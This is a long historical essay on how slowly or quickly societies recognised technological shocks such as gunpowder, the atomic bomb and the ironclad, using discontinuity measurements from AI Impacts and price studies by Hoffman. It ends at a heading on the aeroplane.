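# How quickly societies recognise sudden technological shocks

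## What it means for a society to recognise a new technology

A technological shock is a new capability so far beyond earlier ones that existing plans and institutions no longer fit. Governments, armed forces and publics have taken very different lengths of time to grasp such shocks. The usual examples are gunpowder, which took centuries to transform war in Europe, and the atomic bomb, whose significance much of the world accepted within days of the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich discussed both in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994), a survey of as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, and cannon reached European battlefields in significant numbers some sixty years later, but their fire did not force many besieged cities to surrender until the 1420s.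 Krepinevich wrote that the nuclear shift was so radical that it convinced "nearly all observers" that the character of war had changed.

The familiar contrast between gunpowder and the atomic bomb compares two different things. The gunpowder figure covers the time from a recipe to armies with good guns, siege trains to move them and money to pay for both, while the bomb figure covers only the time from an explosion to a belief about its importance. Krepinevich also gave a nuclear figure comparable to the gunpowder one: the weapons, the ballistic missiles to carry them, and the doctrine and organisations to match took roughly fifteen years to emerge. That is about six times faster than the near-century between the first appearance of cannon in large numbers and the sieges of the 1420s, which is still a large difference but far smaller than days against centuries. The familiar contrast also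 leaves out how soon Europeans knew that guns existed.

### Awareness, understanding and adaptation

A society recognises a new technology in three stages. The first is awareness, when people know that the technology exists and works. The second is understanding, when they grasp roughly what it can do and what follows from that. The third is adaptation, when institutions change their budgets, doctrine, law or organisation to fit the technology.

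The American Civil War shows how far apart awareness, understanding and adaptation can be. Generals on both sides knew about the rifled musket because their own men carried it. Yet, as Krepinevich recounts in The National Interest, years passed before either side clearly realised that its longer range had made the massed attacks of Napoleon's day ineffective, and commanders went on ordering such attacks at Fredericksburg and Gettysburg. Adaptation was obvious by 1864, when armies dug in wherever they halted and Sherman's men threw away their bayonets but kept their shovels. The same generals had exploited the railway and the telegraph quite quickly, so a general slowness to learn does not explain the delay over rifles.

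France in 1940 failed at a later stage. The German campaign in Poland had already shown what fast armoured columns with air support could do, and the British and French had tanks roughly equal to Germany's in number and quality. But the Allies had not developed the formations or methods to use their tanks in the same way, and France fell in six weeks.

Understanding is the hardest of the three stages to date, because any date is partly a judgement by whoever sets it. Laws and budgets have dates, but a belief may spread quickly and turn out to be half right. The defence scholar Paul Mitchell notes that people widely believed straight after the Second World War that the atomic bomb had revolutionised warfare, yet its role since then has been latent, and only time can confirm such a claim. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who sees a "revolution in military affairs" as an interpretation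 that people place on events, with no objective time and place.

Slow adaptation does not necessarily mean slow understanding, because a government may understand the significance of a new weapon but lack the capacity to respond. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz (2010) examined how the financial and organisational demands of new ways of fighting affect which states adopt them. He calls the money and organisational flexibility that a state needs "adoption capacity".

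### Where the clock starts

A recognition lag is the time from a stated starting point to awareness, understanding or adaptation. The two common starting points are the first working device and the first demonstration, which is an event where outsiders can see for themselves that the capability works.

The choice matters because first devices are usually poor. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) notes that the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first apparatus for purifying penicillin made too little to save the first patient, and the first laser gave a spot too dim to photograph for publication. Engineers trying to make something work at all tend to sacrifice everything else. Korzekwa offers this as an impression, and gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the patterns in his essay is mostly wrong.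 But if he is right about first devices, a lag counted from the first one includes time when the technology was still poor, and so overstates how slowly society recognised it. Early cannon fit this reading fairly well. Longer barrels, cheaper iron and better powder all came before the sieges of the 1420s, and a commander who put little trust in a gun of 1330 may have been right.

Korzekwa's clearest exception is the first nuclear weapon. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built it, needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce material, so its engineers solved many practical problems before the first test. The first use in war came three weeks after that test. The two starting points therefore almost coincide for the bomb, and this alone makes recognition look faster than it does for a technology that remained a curiosity for decades.

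### Whose recognition

"Society" covers at least four groups: insiders, governments as a whole, the armed forces, and publics. Insiders are the scientists, engineers and officials who know of a capability before anyone demonstrates it publicly. These groups can recognise the same technology years apart, and not always in the order one would expect.

Armed forces can misjudge their own equipment. In November 1917, at Cambrai, nearly five hundred British tanks led an attack that broke the German lines on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. Senior British commanders were as surprised as anyone, according to Krepinevich in The National Interest, and had no plan to exploit such a breakthrough.

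The public sometimes embraces a new technology before funders do. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 could carry a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. The public was immediately aware of the cable and delighted by it, and New York held a parade. But the cable failed within about a month, and it took eight years to get another one working, mostly for lack of support.

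Insiders also disagree among themselves. Before the atomic bomb was tested, Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of its power, and some expected it to fail outright. They knew about the project years before the public did, but they were not yet certain, as the public soon would be, that the bomb worked.

How far a change reaches determines which of these groups has to recognise it. The Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* cites the historians Knox and Murray, who distinguish military revolutions, which transform societies and states, from smaller clusters of change that affect only the military. They list five military revolutions since about 1618, including nuclear weapons with ballistic missiles. The public has much more need to know about a weapon aimed at its cities than about a new infantry drill.

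### Measuring suddenness

How fast people recognise a shock presumably depends on how abrupt it is, and abruptness can be measured separately from people's reactions. The research group AI Impacts did this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases meant to help judge whether artificial intelligence might advance by a sudden jump. The investigation measures each discontinuity, or jump in a measured quantity, by the number of years of earlier progress it equals.

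AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how to measure a sudden technological advance in years of progress at the earlier rate. Researchers choose a quantity, collect its record values over time, and calculate the average rate of progress up to the last record before the jump, normally assuming linear or exponential growth. They then work out how many years it would have taken to reach the new record at that rate, and subtract the years that actually passed. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. It adds "robust" when a researcher judges that the jump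 clearly departs from an established trend.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. In Grace's (2015) short version of the calculation, relative effectiveness doubled fewer than two times in 1,100 years, so each doubling took at least 550 years. It then doubled more than eleven times with the first nuclear weapons. At 550 years each, eleven doublings would take just over 6,000 years.

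The fuller calculation uses a value of 0.5 for the gunpowder of the year 800, 1.85 for the strongest explosive of 1942, and 4,500 for the bomb of 1945. Going from 0.5 to 1.85 is about 1.9 doublings in 1,142 years, or some 605 years per doubling. Going from 1.85 to 4,500 is about 11.25 doublings. In one line:

11.25 doublings × 605 years − 3 years elapsed ≈ 6,800 years

AI Impacts rounds this to about 7,000 years. That figure looks far too precise for an estimate based on five data points and an assumption of exponential growth, but dropping the early gunpowder value or assuming linear growth still gives a jump of more than 3,000 years. The comparison also counts the whole mass of the bomb but only the explosive filling of older weapons, which makes the jump look slightly smaller than it was.

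Other cases depend more on which trend is used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was some 400 years ahead of its trend. But ship sizes had been growing along a steeper, accelerating curve, and Grace found that extending that curve reduces the lead to between 11 and 13 years.

A discontinuity doesn't measure importance either. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses the example of the George Washington Bridge, which in 1931 beat the record for the longest suspension span by more than 500 metres, after a century in which the record had risen by 3.8 metres a year. No institution had to reorganise because of the bridge. Penicillin was important, but it produced no discontinuity in any of the syphilis statistics that AI Impacts examined.

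Large technological jumps are uncommon, but it is hard to say how uncommon. Grace's group counted ten events behind large, robust discontinuities in 38 trends, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such discontinuity. The group deliberately looked for jumps, so its sample heavily overrepresents them. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately estimates that four in fifty technologies would show a large jump, though its author suspects this is still too high.

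### The same bomb, measured by cost

Whether a jump appears can depend on which quantity is measured. AI Impacts also compared the cost of a given amount of explosive energy before and after 1945, mostly in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, 1946: cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
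| Early atomic bombs, 1946: average, including the Manhattan Project | $111,000 |
| Planned US arsenal of 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

Measured by cost for their explosive power, the first atomic bombs were no improvement and may have been worse than earlier explosives. The evidence is thin. The cost of one more bomb rests on an offhand figure that a pilot gave an admiral just before take-off, the 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, and AI Impacts found no long run of earlier prices to calculate a discontinuity from. It concludes only that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap for their power.

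AI Impacts quotes a Brookings Institution summary according to which the United States had thoroughly integrated nuclear weapons into its forces by 1950 on the assumption that they were relatively inexpensive, which nobody ever validated. In this case, the country adapted to a new technology before it understood how much it would cost.

The difference between the two measures probably affects recognition too. Across the trends it studied, AI Impacts found far more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to overall value. Single features are also easier to show in a demonstration. In August 1945 anyone could see that one aircraft had destroyed a city, but the cost per ton of explosive power had to be calculated and was secret.

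### Gradual to insiders, sudden to everyone else

Aviation is the clearest case of steady progress arriving as a shock. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic, held by ocean liners, until they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew it without stopping in 16 hours, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace attributes the jump in the record to aeroplanes reaching this range. People who followed aviation could have seen the jump coming, but people who watched only crossing times had no warning.

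Secrecy can make a technology seem sudden by hiding the intermediate steps, and so can ordinary inattention. In the 1990s, when commentators were announcing a new revolution in military affairs, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Signs of a Revolution* objected that the word "revolution" wrongly implied suddenness, because the change came from technology that others had pioneered years before and that had since matured.

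Part of the disagreement is about time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses world economic output over the past 10,000 years as its example. The figures fit a single accelerating curve, so growth is continuous, but the industrial revolution seems sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay calls this "continuous, but fast".

The atomic bomb was less sudden for physicists than its reputation suggests. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. If explosives had grown stronger gradually over those years, each year would still have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Historians would still have called that progress abrupt, even though physicists could have followed every step.

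Nuclear weapons continued to improve rapidly after 1945, which made them harder to understand fully. Conventional explosives had gained about 20 per cent in energy per kilogram over the previous century. Between 1945 and 1960, the best nuclear weapons went from 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram to 5 million times. An official who had fully understood the bomb of 1945 was dealing with a weapon about a thousand times more powerful for its weight by 1960.

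## Gunpowder from the 900s to 1600

The first recorded use of gunpowder in war was in China in 919. Guns that fired a ball fitting the barrel appeared nearly four centuries later, and for most of that time gunpowder weapons were incendiaries.

### From fire lance to gun in China

Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder by accident while looking for elixirs. In *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu*, a lecture on the Chinese origins of the gun, Needham (1979) cites a Taoist book, probably from the eighth or ninth century, which warned that experimenters mixing sulphur, saltpetre and honey had scorched their faces and burnt down their houses. In 919 gunpowder was used only to ignite a flamethrower. By about 1000 soldiers were throwing simple powder bombs from trebuchets, siege engines with a long throwing arm that crews swung by pulling ropes, and in 1044 a military encyclopaedia printed gunpowder recipes.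 These early mixtures did not explode because they contained too little saltpetre, which supplies the oxygen for burning. Needham compares them to rocket fuel that goes off with a "whoosh".

Weak powder was still useful in a siege. In 1126 the defenders of Kaifeng threw "thunder bombs" at the Jurchen army at night, and their commander reported that the attackers howled with fright. The same wars made the fire lance common, a tube of powder tied to a spear that shot flames more than ten feet and burned for perhaps five minutes. At the siege of De'an in 1132 the commander Chen Gui prepared more than twenty of them, each worked by two men, and drove off the crews pushing siege towers towards his walls. *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* (2022) treats De'an as perhaps the earliest indisputable record of the weapon. Needham dates the weapon to about 950, based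 on a silk banner that shows a demon aiming one at the Buddha.

Chinese commanders seem to have recognised the value of gunpowder weapons fairly quickly. In 1163 an officer named Wei Sheng mounted fire lances on several hundred carts to protect his catapults, and the Song court ordered other divisions to copy him. The Chinese had bombs long before the first court firework that Needham describes, a powder-filled bamboo tube from the late twelfth century, so the old story that they used gunpowder only for fireworks has the order of events roughly backwards.

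In the thirteenth century, Chinese makers raised the proportion of saltpetre in gunpowder, and it began to explode properly. Macmillan's *Zooming In* quotes an eyewitness to the Mongol war that began in 1231, who saw a bomb from Kaifeng leave attackers "blown to bits". Meanwhile, users of fire lances had discovered that stones and scrap packed into the tube did more harm than the flame.

The last step to a true gun was a projectile that filled the barrel, so that the gas pushed it instead of leaking past. Nobody can date that step exactly. A bronze gun from Gansu, possibly cast between 1214 and 1227, held a nine-centimetre ball in a twelve-centimetre muzzle. The Xanadu gun of 1298, found in the ruins of the Mongol summer palace, carries a serial number, so its makers were already producing guns in series. Needham dates the true gun to about 1290, but the historian Tonio Andrade, quoted in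 Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons*, thinks even the Xanadu gun may have been closer to a fire lance. The recognition lag for gunpowder therefore depends heavily on what counts as the first working device. Starting with the fire lance of 950 instead of the gun of 1290 adds 340 years to the lag.

China adapted quickly if measured from 1290. The founder of the Ming dynasty used guns heavily in the wars that brought him to power in 1368, and by 1380, under the dynasty's rules, gunners were to make up a tenth of the infantry. In an army of at least 1.3 million, that meant at least 130,000 gunners. Their share reached about 20 per cent in the 1430s and 1440s and 30 per cent by 1466, a level European infantry did not reach until the mid-1500s.

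### The first European guns

Europeans took about thirty years to become aware of guns after the first ones appeared among them, and perhaps much less. The University of Oxford's *Firearms* lists documented uses in France in 1324, Florence in 1326 and England in 1327. The earliest European picture of a gun is in a manuscript that Walter de Milemete prepared for Edward III of England in 1326–27. It shows a knight firing a giant arrow from a vase-shaped barrel. In the 1350s Petrarch complained that guns, until recently rare marvels, were now "as common and familiar as any other kind of arms". He was lamenting human wickedness and may have exaggerated, but he could hardly have written this if guns were still obscure.

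The cannon that Petrarch's readers knew about were poor weapons. Smiths could not yet cast a large iron barrel without flaws, so they built many of the early cannon from iron bars held together by hoops, like a wooden cask. Gas escaped at the joint between the barrel and the powder chamber. Guns burst often enough to frighten their crews, and as late as 1460 one killed King James II of Scotland, who was standing nearby to watch it fire.

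It is not entirely clear how the first cannon compared with older siege engines. Quillette's *Europe's Big Bang* judges that by the 1360s cannon had not proved much more effective than catapults and trebuchets, and did not justify their cost. It later argues that even the crudest bombards, or big siege guns, were better than the older engines at breaking walls. Both judgements can be right only if the size of the guns made the difference, and events at Odruik suggest that it did.

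Philip the Bold, duke of Burgundy, began to invest heavily in large guns in 1369. In 1377 he took more than a hundred new cannon on campaign against the English around Calais, including one that fired a stone ball of about 450 livres (220 kilograms). The garrison of the castle at Odruik expected to hold out, but about 200 rounds reduced much of the wall to rubble, and the defenders surrendered before Philip could send his men through the breach. Quillette calls this the first clear-cut victory of guns over a castle.

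Philip had been paying for his guns for eight years before anyone saw such a result, so at least one ruler recognised their promise in advance. Even after Odruik, gunfire did not force many besieged cities to surrender until the 1420s. Few princes could afford a hundred cannon, and Odruik was a castle, much smaller than a walled city.

### Constantinople, Italy and the new fortress

The Ottoman siege of Constantinople in 1453 is the best-known victory involving early cannon, and it shows how limited the weapon still was. Sultan Mehmed II's largest gun threw stone balls of around half a tonne but fired only about seven times a day. The defenders filled the gaps in the wall with earth and timber between shots and at night. The city held out for about seven weeks, until infantry stormed the battered section of the wall.

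According to the Byzantine historian Doukas, the gun's maker, a Hungarian named Orban, first worked for the emperor in Constantinople, who could not pay him properly. If Doukas is right, the emperor lacked only the money to make use of Orban's expertise.

When Charles VIII of France invaded Italy in 1494, his army brought bronze guns that fired iron balls and kept pace with the troops on horse-drawn carriages. The Florentine historian Francesco Guicciardini wrote that the French fired so fast, and with such force, that they did in hours what had taken Italians days. Florence had owned cannon since 1326, but Italian rulers had not grasped what a better version would do. Machiavelli noted in *The Art of War* (1521) that before 1494 Italians built their battlements only half a *braccio* thick, or about thirty centimetres.

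Italians responded quickly. In 1500 the people of Pisa, under attack by French and Florentine troops, built a bank of earth behind the wall that the guns were breaking, and the attackers failed to get in. Italian architects had been trying out low, thick, angled defences since before the invasion, and governments now paid for them. The new fortresses had squat walls backed with earth, which absorbed shot instead of shattering. Pointed bastions stuck out so that guns on each one could sweep the ground in front of its neighbours. Guicciardini thought that attackers kept their advantage until 1521, when the defence of Milan taught commanders how to hold a city again. On his dating, Italians took 27 years to adapt to the French guns, after more than a century and a half in which older, worse guns had not forced them to.

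### Machiavelli's doubts

Later writers have often cited Machiavelli as an intelligent observer who missed the importance of gunpowder. In a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, he considered whether artillery deserved its reputation, and he thought the Romans could have conquered as much as they did even if their enemies had owned cannon.

Machiavelli was emphatic that no wall, however thick, could survive artillery for more than a few days. He argued that guns would have helped the Romans more than their enemies, since the Romans were usually the ones attacking. He was sceptical about artillery in battle, and pointed to Novara in 1513, where Swiss infantry without guns or cavalry attacked and routed a French army that had artillery. *The Art of War* adds that infantry are a low target, so a heavy gun aimed slightly too high shoots over their heads and one aimed slightly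 too low hits the ground. In the imaginary battle at the centre of the book, the guns fire once before the two armies close.

Machiavelli was right about the tall medieval walls he had seen fall, but bastions soon made his estimate of a few days far too short. His view of battles was a fair reading of Novara, but it was soon out of date. In April 1522, the year after *The Art of War* came out, Spanish handgunners behind a sunken road at Bicocca, near Milan, shot down some three thousand of the same Swiss infantry. Machiavelli understood rather well what the guns of his day could do, but he wrongly expected the guns of the next few years to do no more.

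### How fast guns improved

Machiavelli's mistake is easier to understand when one sees how slowly guns were changing. The economic historian Philip Hoffman found a way to measure this from prices. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, starts from the fact that the price of a gun depends on the wages, metal, fuel and equipment that go into it, and on how efficiently gunsmiths turn these into guns. If guns get cheaper relative to everything that goes into them, gunsmiths must be getting more gun out of the same labour and materials. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity. In symbols:

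ln(p/w₀) = a − bt + s₁ ln(w₁/w₀) + … + sₙ ln(wₙ/w₀)

Here p is the price of the gun, w₀ the wage of a skilled worker, and w₁ to wₙ the prices of the other inputs. Each s is the share of total cost that goes to one input, a is a constant and t is the year. The number b is the yearly growth of productivity, estimated from the part of the fall in price that cheaper inputs do not explain.

The method works only if gun prices followed costs. This requires many small producers, free entry to the trade and competitive markets for labour and materials. Hoffman argues that western Europe came close enough to these conditions, since even village blacksmiths could make a matchlock musket, and governments bought elsewhere if they thought a price too high.

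Medieval accounts rarely give all the prices for the same year, so he used two shortcuts. One compares gun prices with an index of long-run input costs, in which labour counts for half. The other compares gun prices with those of a civilian product made in a similar way and with little technical change. He used spades for England and lathing nails for France.

| Weapon and period | Growth per year, against input costs | Growth per year, against spades or nails |
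|---|---|---|
| English artillery, 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| French artillery, 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets, 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| English pistols, 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| English muskets, 1620–1678 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| French gunpowder, 1359–1765 | not calculated | 0.3% |
| English gunpowder, 1515–1791 | not calculated | 0.8% |

The comparison with spades rests on only ten prices for English artillery and seven for English muskets, and the 0.1 per cent rate for French muskets is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Still, almost all the rates are high for the period, since rates in large sectors of a pre-industrial economy were usually no more than 0.1 per cent a year.

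A commander would barely have noticed these rates, though. At the French artillery rate of 0.6 per cent a year, a budget that bought 100 cannon at the start of a decade could buy 106 at the end, if wages and metal prices stayed the same. By the end of a thirty-year career it could buy about 120, and productivity would take some 116 years to double. The almost sevenfold growth from 1463 to 1785 was spread over several lifetimes.

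In the fastest case, the handguns that Frankfurt bought between 1399 and 1431, productivity rose by 3 per cent a year as metalworkers learned to use less copper. At that rate, the same money would buy about a third more guns after ten years, which a city treasurer might well have noticed. These guns were made soon after the weapon's invention, when makers learn fastest, and most early price records begin too late to cover that stage.

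A more serious limitation is that prices measure how cheaply smiths made guns, not how well the guns worked. Hoffman therefore also estimated the rate of successful fire in the French army. Around 1600 a soldier with a matchlock got off about one shot a minute, and half of his attempts misfired. Only about 40 per cent of the infantry carried guns. By 1750 the rate of successful fire per infantryman had risen tenfold, thanks to the flintlock, the ramrod, the paper cartridge and the bayonet, which let armies replace pikes with guns. This is an increase of 1.5 per cent a year, or 16 per cent in a decade.

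Averages also hide local shocks, such as the great change that the garrison of Odruik faced in one afternoon. But most commanders, in most decades, would have seen guns change little from year to year, with no jump of the kind that a discontinuity measures.

### Did rulers fail to see, or were the guns poor?

One explanation for gunpowder's long lag is that rulers failed to see how important the weapon was. Another is that early guns were poor and rulers judged them correctly.

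For sieges, the European record mostly supports the second explanation. Princes bought guns from the 1320s onwards, when they were expensive and liable to burst, and bought more as they improved. Frankfurt's early handguns, for example, were not very effective, as Hoffman notes, but cities acquired them in large numbers because men could fire them at attackers from the tops of medieval walls, which were too thin to carry heavier weapons. City councils that bought a mediocre gun for the one job it could do seem to have recognised the technology's usefulness. Philip the Bold's eight years of spending before Odruik support the same conclusion.

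The poor quality of early guns does less to explain their use in field battles, where China and Europe differed greatly. In the late fourteenth century, a tenth of Ming infantry carried guns, which were small, light and short. Europeans had guns by then too, but did not use them in large numbers on the battlefield until the fifteenth century, and perhaps not until late in it. If Ming generals could win with such weapons, poor quality cannot be the whole reason European generals used so few.

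*A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* suggests that training explains the difference between China and Europe. Early guns took so long to reload that they were useful in the field mainly when ranks of gunners took turns, one firing while the others reloaded. This manoeuvre, called the countermarch, fails under attack unless the men have practised it until it is automatic. The Ming had a large standing army that drilled constantly, and most European states did not. The article allows that Chinese guns may simply have been better. If training was the obstacle, though, European rulers could have fully understood guns and still been unable to use them in battle, because they lacked what Horowitz calls adoption capacity.

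Italy before 1494 is the clearest case of a failure to recognise what artillery could do. French artillery had already driven the English out of most of France by 1453, and Italian rulers had money, engineers and guns of their own, yet they still relied on thin, high walls. This kind of failure explains only a few decades of the lag in one region, and most of the lag was due to poor guns and untrained armies.

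### Portuguese guns in Ming China

If poor guns caused most of the delay, rulers should have adopted good guns quickly when they first saw them. Two East Asian countries offer a test, because European guns reached them in the sixteenth century, after two hundred years of improvement elsewhere.

Portuguese ships reached southern China in the 1510s. Ming fleets fought them off the coast of Guangdong in 1521 and 1522 and captured some of their guns. By the mid-1520s, roughly ten years after the Chinese first saw the weapon, government workshops were making copies. The Chinese called it *folangji*, "Frankish device". Needham applies the name to Portuguese handguns, though historians more often use it for a light breech-loading cannon, whose crew could keep firing quickly by swapping in chambers already filled with powder.

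This fits the view that rulers readily recognise a good gun, but China was a special case. Its foundries had been casting guns for more than two centuries, and its generals already knew that guns mattered, so they only had to see that these were better.

China fell behind Europe despite its quick copying. In the last decades of the Ming, the official Xu Guangqi was again urging the army to adopt western arms, this time against the Manchus. In the seventeenth century, Chinese emperors had Jesuit missionaries help them make better cannon. The Jesuits knew no more about casting metal than Chinese craftsmen, and perhaps less, but they had books on designing and testing guns that drew on experience from European wars. Xu's price estimates of 1619 and 1630 suggest that a musket cost three to nine times as much in China as in France or England, relative to food prices, though two estimates are too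 few to prove much.

Historians disagree about when and why China fell behind. Hoffman (2008), in *The politics and economics of Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, argues that western European rulers were in effect competing in a tournament that rewarded heavy spending on better guns, while rulers in China, Japan, India and the Ottoman Empire had much less reason to spend. He later expanded the argument into a book. Eloranta (2016) summarises the argument in a review: China collected low taxes and faced mainly nomads, so it did not invest consistently in gunpowder. Eloranta finds this persuasive but thinks Hoffman underrates the importance of Europe's access to cheap loans.

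Andrade dates China's decline later than Hoffman does. His book *The Gunpowder Age*, as outlined in China Research Center's *Gun*, holds that China went on innovating with gunpowder until the early 1700s and then lost practice during a long peace that began around 1760. Hoffman puts China, Japan and the Ottomans all behind Europe by the late 1600s at the latest. The direction of trade is good evidence for Hoffman's date, since European gunfounders and officers sold their skills in Asia and hardly any Asian experts did the same in Europe. Yet both historians tie the pace of improvement to how often a state fought and against whom, and neither explanation depends on rulers failing to recognise the use of guns.

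### Japan from 1543 to Nagashino

Japan is a clearer test than China because guns had played little part in its wars before the Portuguese came. According to the *Teppōki*, a Japanese chronicle of 1606, Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima in 1543 with matchlock guns, and the local lord bought two. His smith copied the barrel but could not close its rear end securely until the following year, when a Portuguese ironworker showed him how. Within about a year of that, the islanders had made several dozen guns. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and rival lords bought guns wherever they could.

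In June 1575, thirty-two years after the landing, the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated Takeda Katsuyori's army at Nagashino. In the traditional account, Nobunaga placed 3,000 gunners in three ranks behind wooden palisades, and the ranks fired in turn, destroying the Takeda cavalry as it charged. Hoffman relies on this account when he credits the Japanese with discovering volley fire some 20 years before western Europeans, who adopted it in the 1590s.

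Many historians of Japan now doubt much of the story. The best early source is the chronicle of Ōta Gyūichi, who served Nobunaga. Ōta puts about 1,000 guns in the main line, a number someone later seems to have changed to 3,000 in one manuscript, and does not mention ranks taking turns to fire. The rotating volleys come from Oze Hoan, who reworked Ōta's chronicle for a popular audience in the early seventeenth century. Sceptics also point out that the Takeda were heavily outnumbered and were attacking prepared defences, so they might have lost even to bows and spears. But Ōta does describe one Takeda unit after another advancing and falling back under gunfire, so the guns clearly did a good deal of the killing.

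*A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* maintains that Ming troops were practising the countermarch with guns around 1400. If so, neither Japan nor Europe discovered it first.

Japan adopted guns quickly, however these disputes are settled. Even on Ōta's lower figure, a Japanese army had at least a thousand guns in one line 32 years after the first two were sold on Tanegashima. In Europe, well over a century passed between the first guns and their use in large numbers on battlefields. Civil war gave Japanese lords an urgent need for guns, but France and England were also at war for most of that century. The more obvious difference is that the lord of Tanegashima bought a gun that already worked, whereas Europeans had to develop theirs.

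## Ironclads, aeroplanes, dreadnoughts and gas, 1859 to 1918

Until the nineteenth century, most changes in weapons came so slowly that soldiers and sailors hardly noticed them. Breemer (2011), in *The Great Race*, a history of naval competition between Britain and France, argues that the second half of the century was the first time people knew that the next war would involve different weapons from the last. In 1858 the British artillery expert Sir Howard Douglas predicted that steam would produce "an entire revolution in naval warfare". By 1880 the American naval officer Edward Very was complaining that fleets changed too fast for any estimate of a navy's strength to stay accurate for long. The period is also well documented, so recognition lags can be measured in months.

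### The ironclad

An ironclad was a steam warship with iron armour and guns that fired explosive shells. The French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans proposed roughly this combination in 1822, and claimed that small armoured steamers with heavy shell guns could destroy the largest wooden battleships. France began testing his gun in 1824 and fitted it across the fleet from 1837, and Britain followed in 1839. Neither navy accepted his conclusion that the wooden battleship was obsolete, and both had good reasons at the time. Firing tests in both countries suggested that iron plates stopped shot no better than oak and threw off more dangerous splinters. Steamers also still relied on paddle wheels, which were easy to hit and took up the space where a battleship carried its guns. The screw propeller solved the problems with paddle wheels in the 1840s.

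Three French floating batteries showed the value of armour in October 1855, during the Crimean War, when they bombarded a Russian fort at Kinburn on the Black Sea. Shells repeatedly hit their four inches of iron and did no serious damage. In 1857 France decided to stop building wooden warships, and in 1858 it laid down *Gloire*, an armoured frigate meant for the open sea.

Britain learned of *Gloire* while she was still under construction. Lieutenant Colonel Claremont, a British officer who visited Toulon, reported that the French had fired steel shot at their new plates from twenty metres, and that the shot had split the plates without going through. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for designing British warships, dismissed the ship as an experiment that would be too heavy and unstable. He soon changed his mind and called for British armoured ships "without a moment's delay". Britain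 laid down HMS *Warrior* in May 1859, six months before France launched *Gloire*. *Warrior* was built entirely of iron, was nearly twice the size of *Gloire*, and entered service in August 1861.

Walker also wrote that Britain had waited because a country with so large a navy had no interest in introducing a new class of costly ships until a foreign power forced it to. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* counts 58 British wooden steam battleships in 1860 against 49 French ones, a lead that ironclads would make worthless. Britain's lag was therefore partly a policy of letting France go first and then outbuilding it. The policy was risky, but it worked, partly because Britain's iron industry was more than four times the size of France's.

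On 8 March 1862, in the American Civil War, the Confederate ironclad *Virginia*, known in Britain as the *Merrimac*, destroyed two wooden warships at Hampton Roads, near the mouth of Chesapeake Bay. The next day it fought the Union ironclad *Monitor* for hours, and neither could seriously damage the other. The news crossed the Atlantic by ship, because the telegraph cable laid in 1858 had failed and nobody had yet replaced it. The House of Commons debated the battle on 31 March, 22 days after the two ironclads fought.

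Several members of Parliament said they had changed their minds, according to Hansard's *Iron plated ships*, the official record of the debate. Sir Frederic Smith had supported a plan for sea forts at Spithead to protect the naval dockyard at Portsmouth. He now wanted to suspend some of them and rely on small armoured ships, which he thought would cost a tenth as much. Sir John Hay, who chaired the official committee on iron plates, had also turned against the forts. The shipbuilder John Laird said the battle had settled the question of wood against iron for ever.

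The war secretary, Sir George Cornewall Lewis, replied that the fight had taught Britain nothing new. The Spectator scornfully remarked that he might as well have denied that the battle took place. Lewis had a point about ships, though. *Warrior* had been in service for seven months, and Smith himself had told the Commons in February, according to Hansard, that the country was building iron-cased ships "to a great extent". Hampton Roads confirmed a decision the Admiralty had made three years earlier, but it was the first proof that most politicians and newspapers could picture.

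Parliament's understanding of the battle between the *Monitor* and the *Merrimac* was patchy. According to Hansard, one peer had heard that the *Merrimac*'s armour was only railway rails lashed to her roof. In the Commons, speakers called the *Monitor* a safe sea-boat because she had come through rough weather from New York. She sank in a gale that December. Britain eventually built forts at Spithead anyway.

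The attack on wooden ships was better founded. Hansard records another member complaining in May 1862 that the navy had wasted £10 million on them since 1854 and that 22 were then under construction. This was a little unfair, because armour had not proved itself in battle until the end of 1855, and for some years afterwards Britain still had to match France's large wooden fleet. But it was reasonable to question the ships that Britain was still building in 1862.

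### The aeroplane and the Wrights' secrecy

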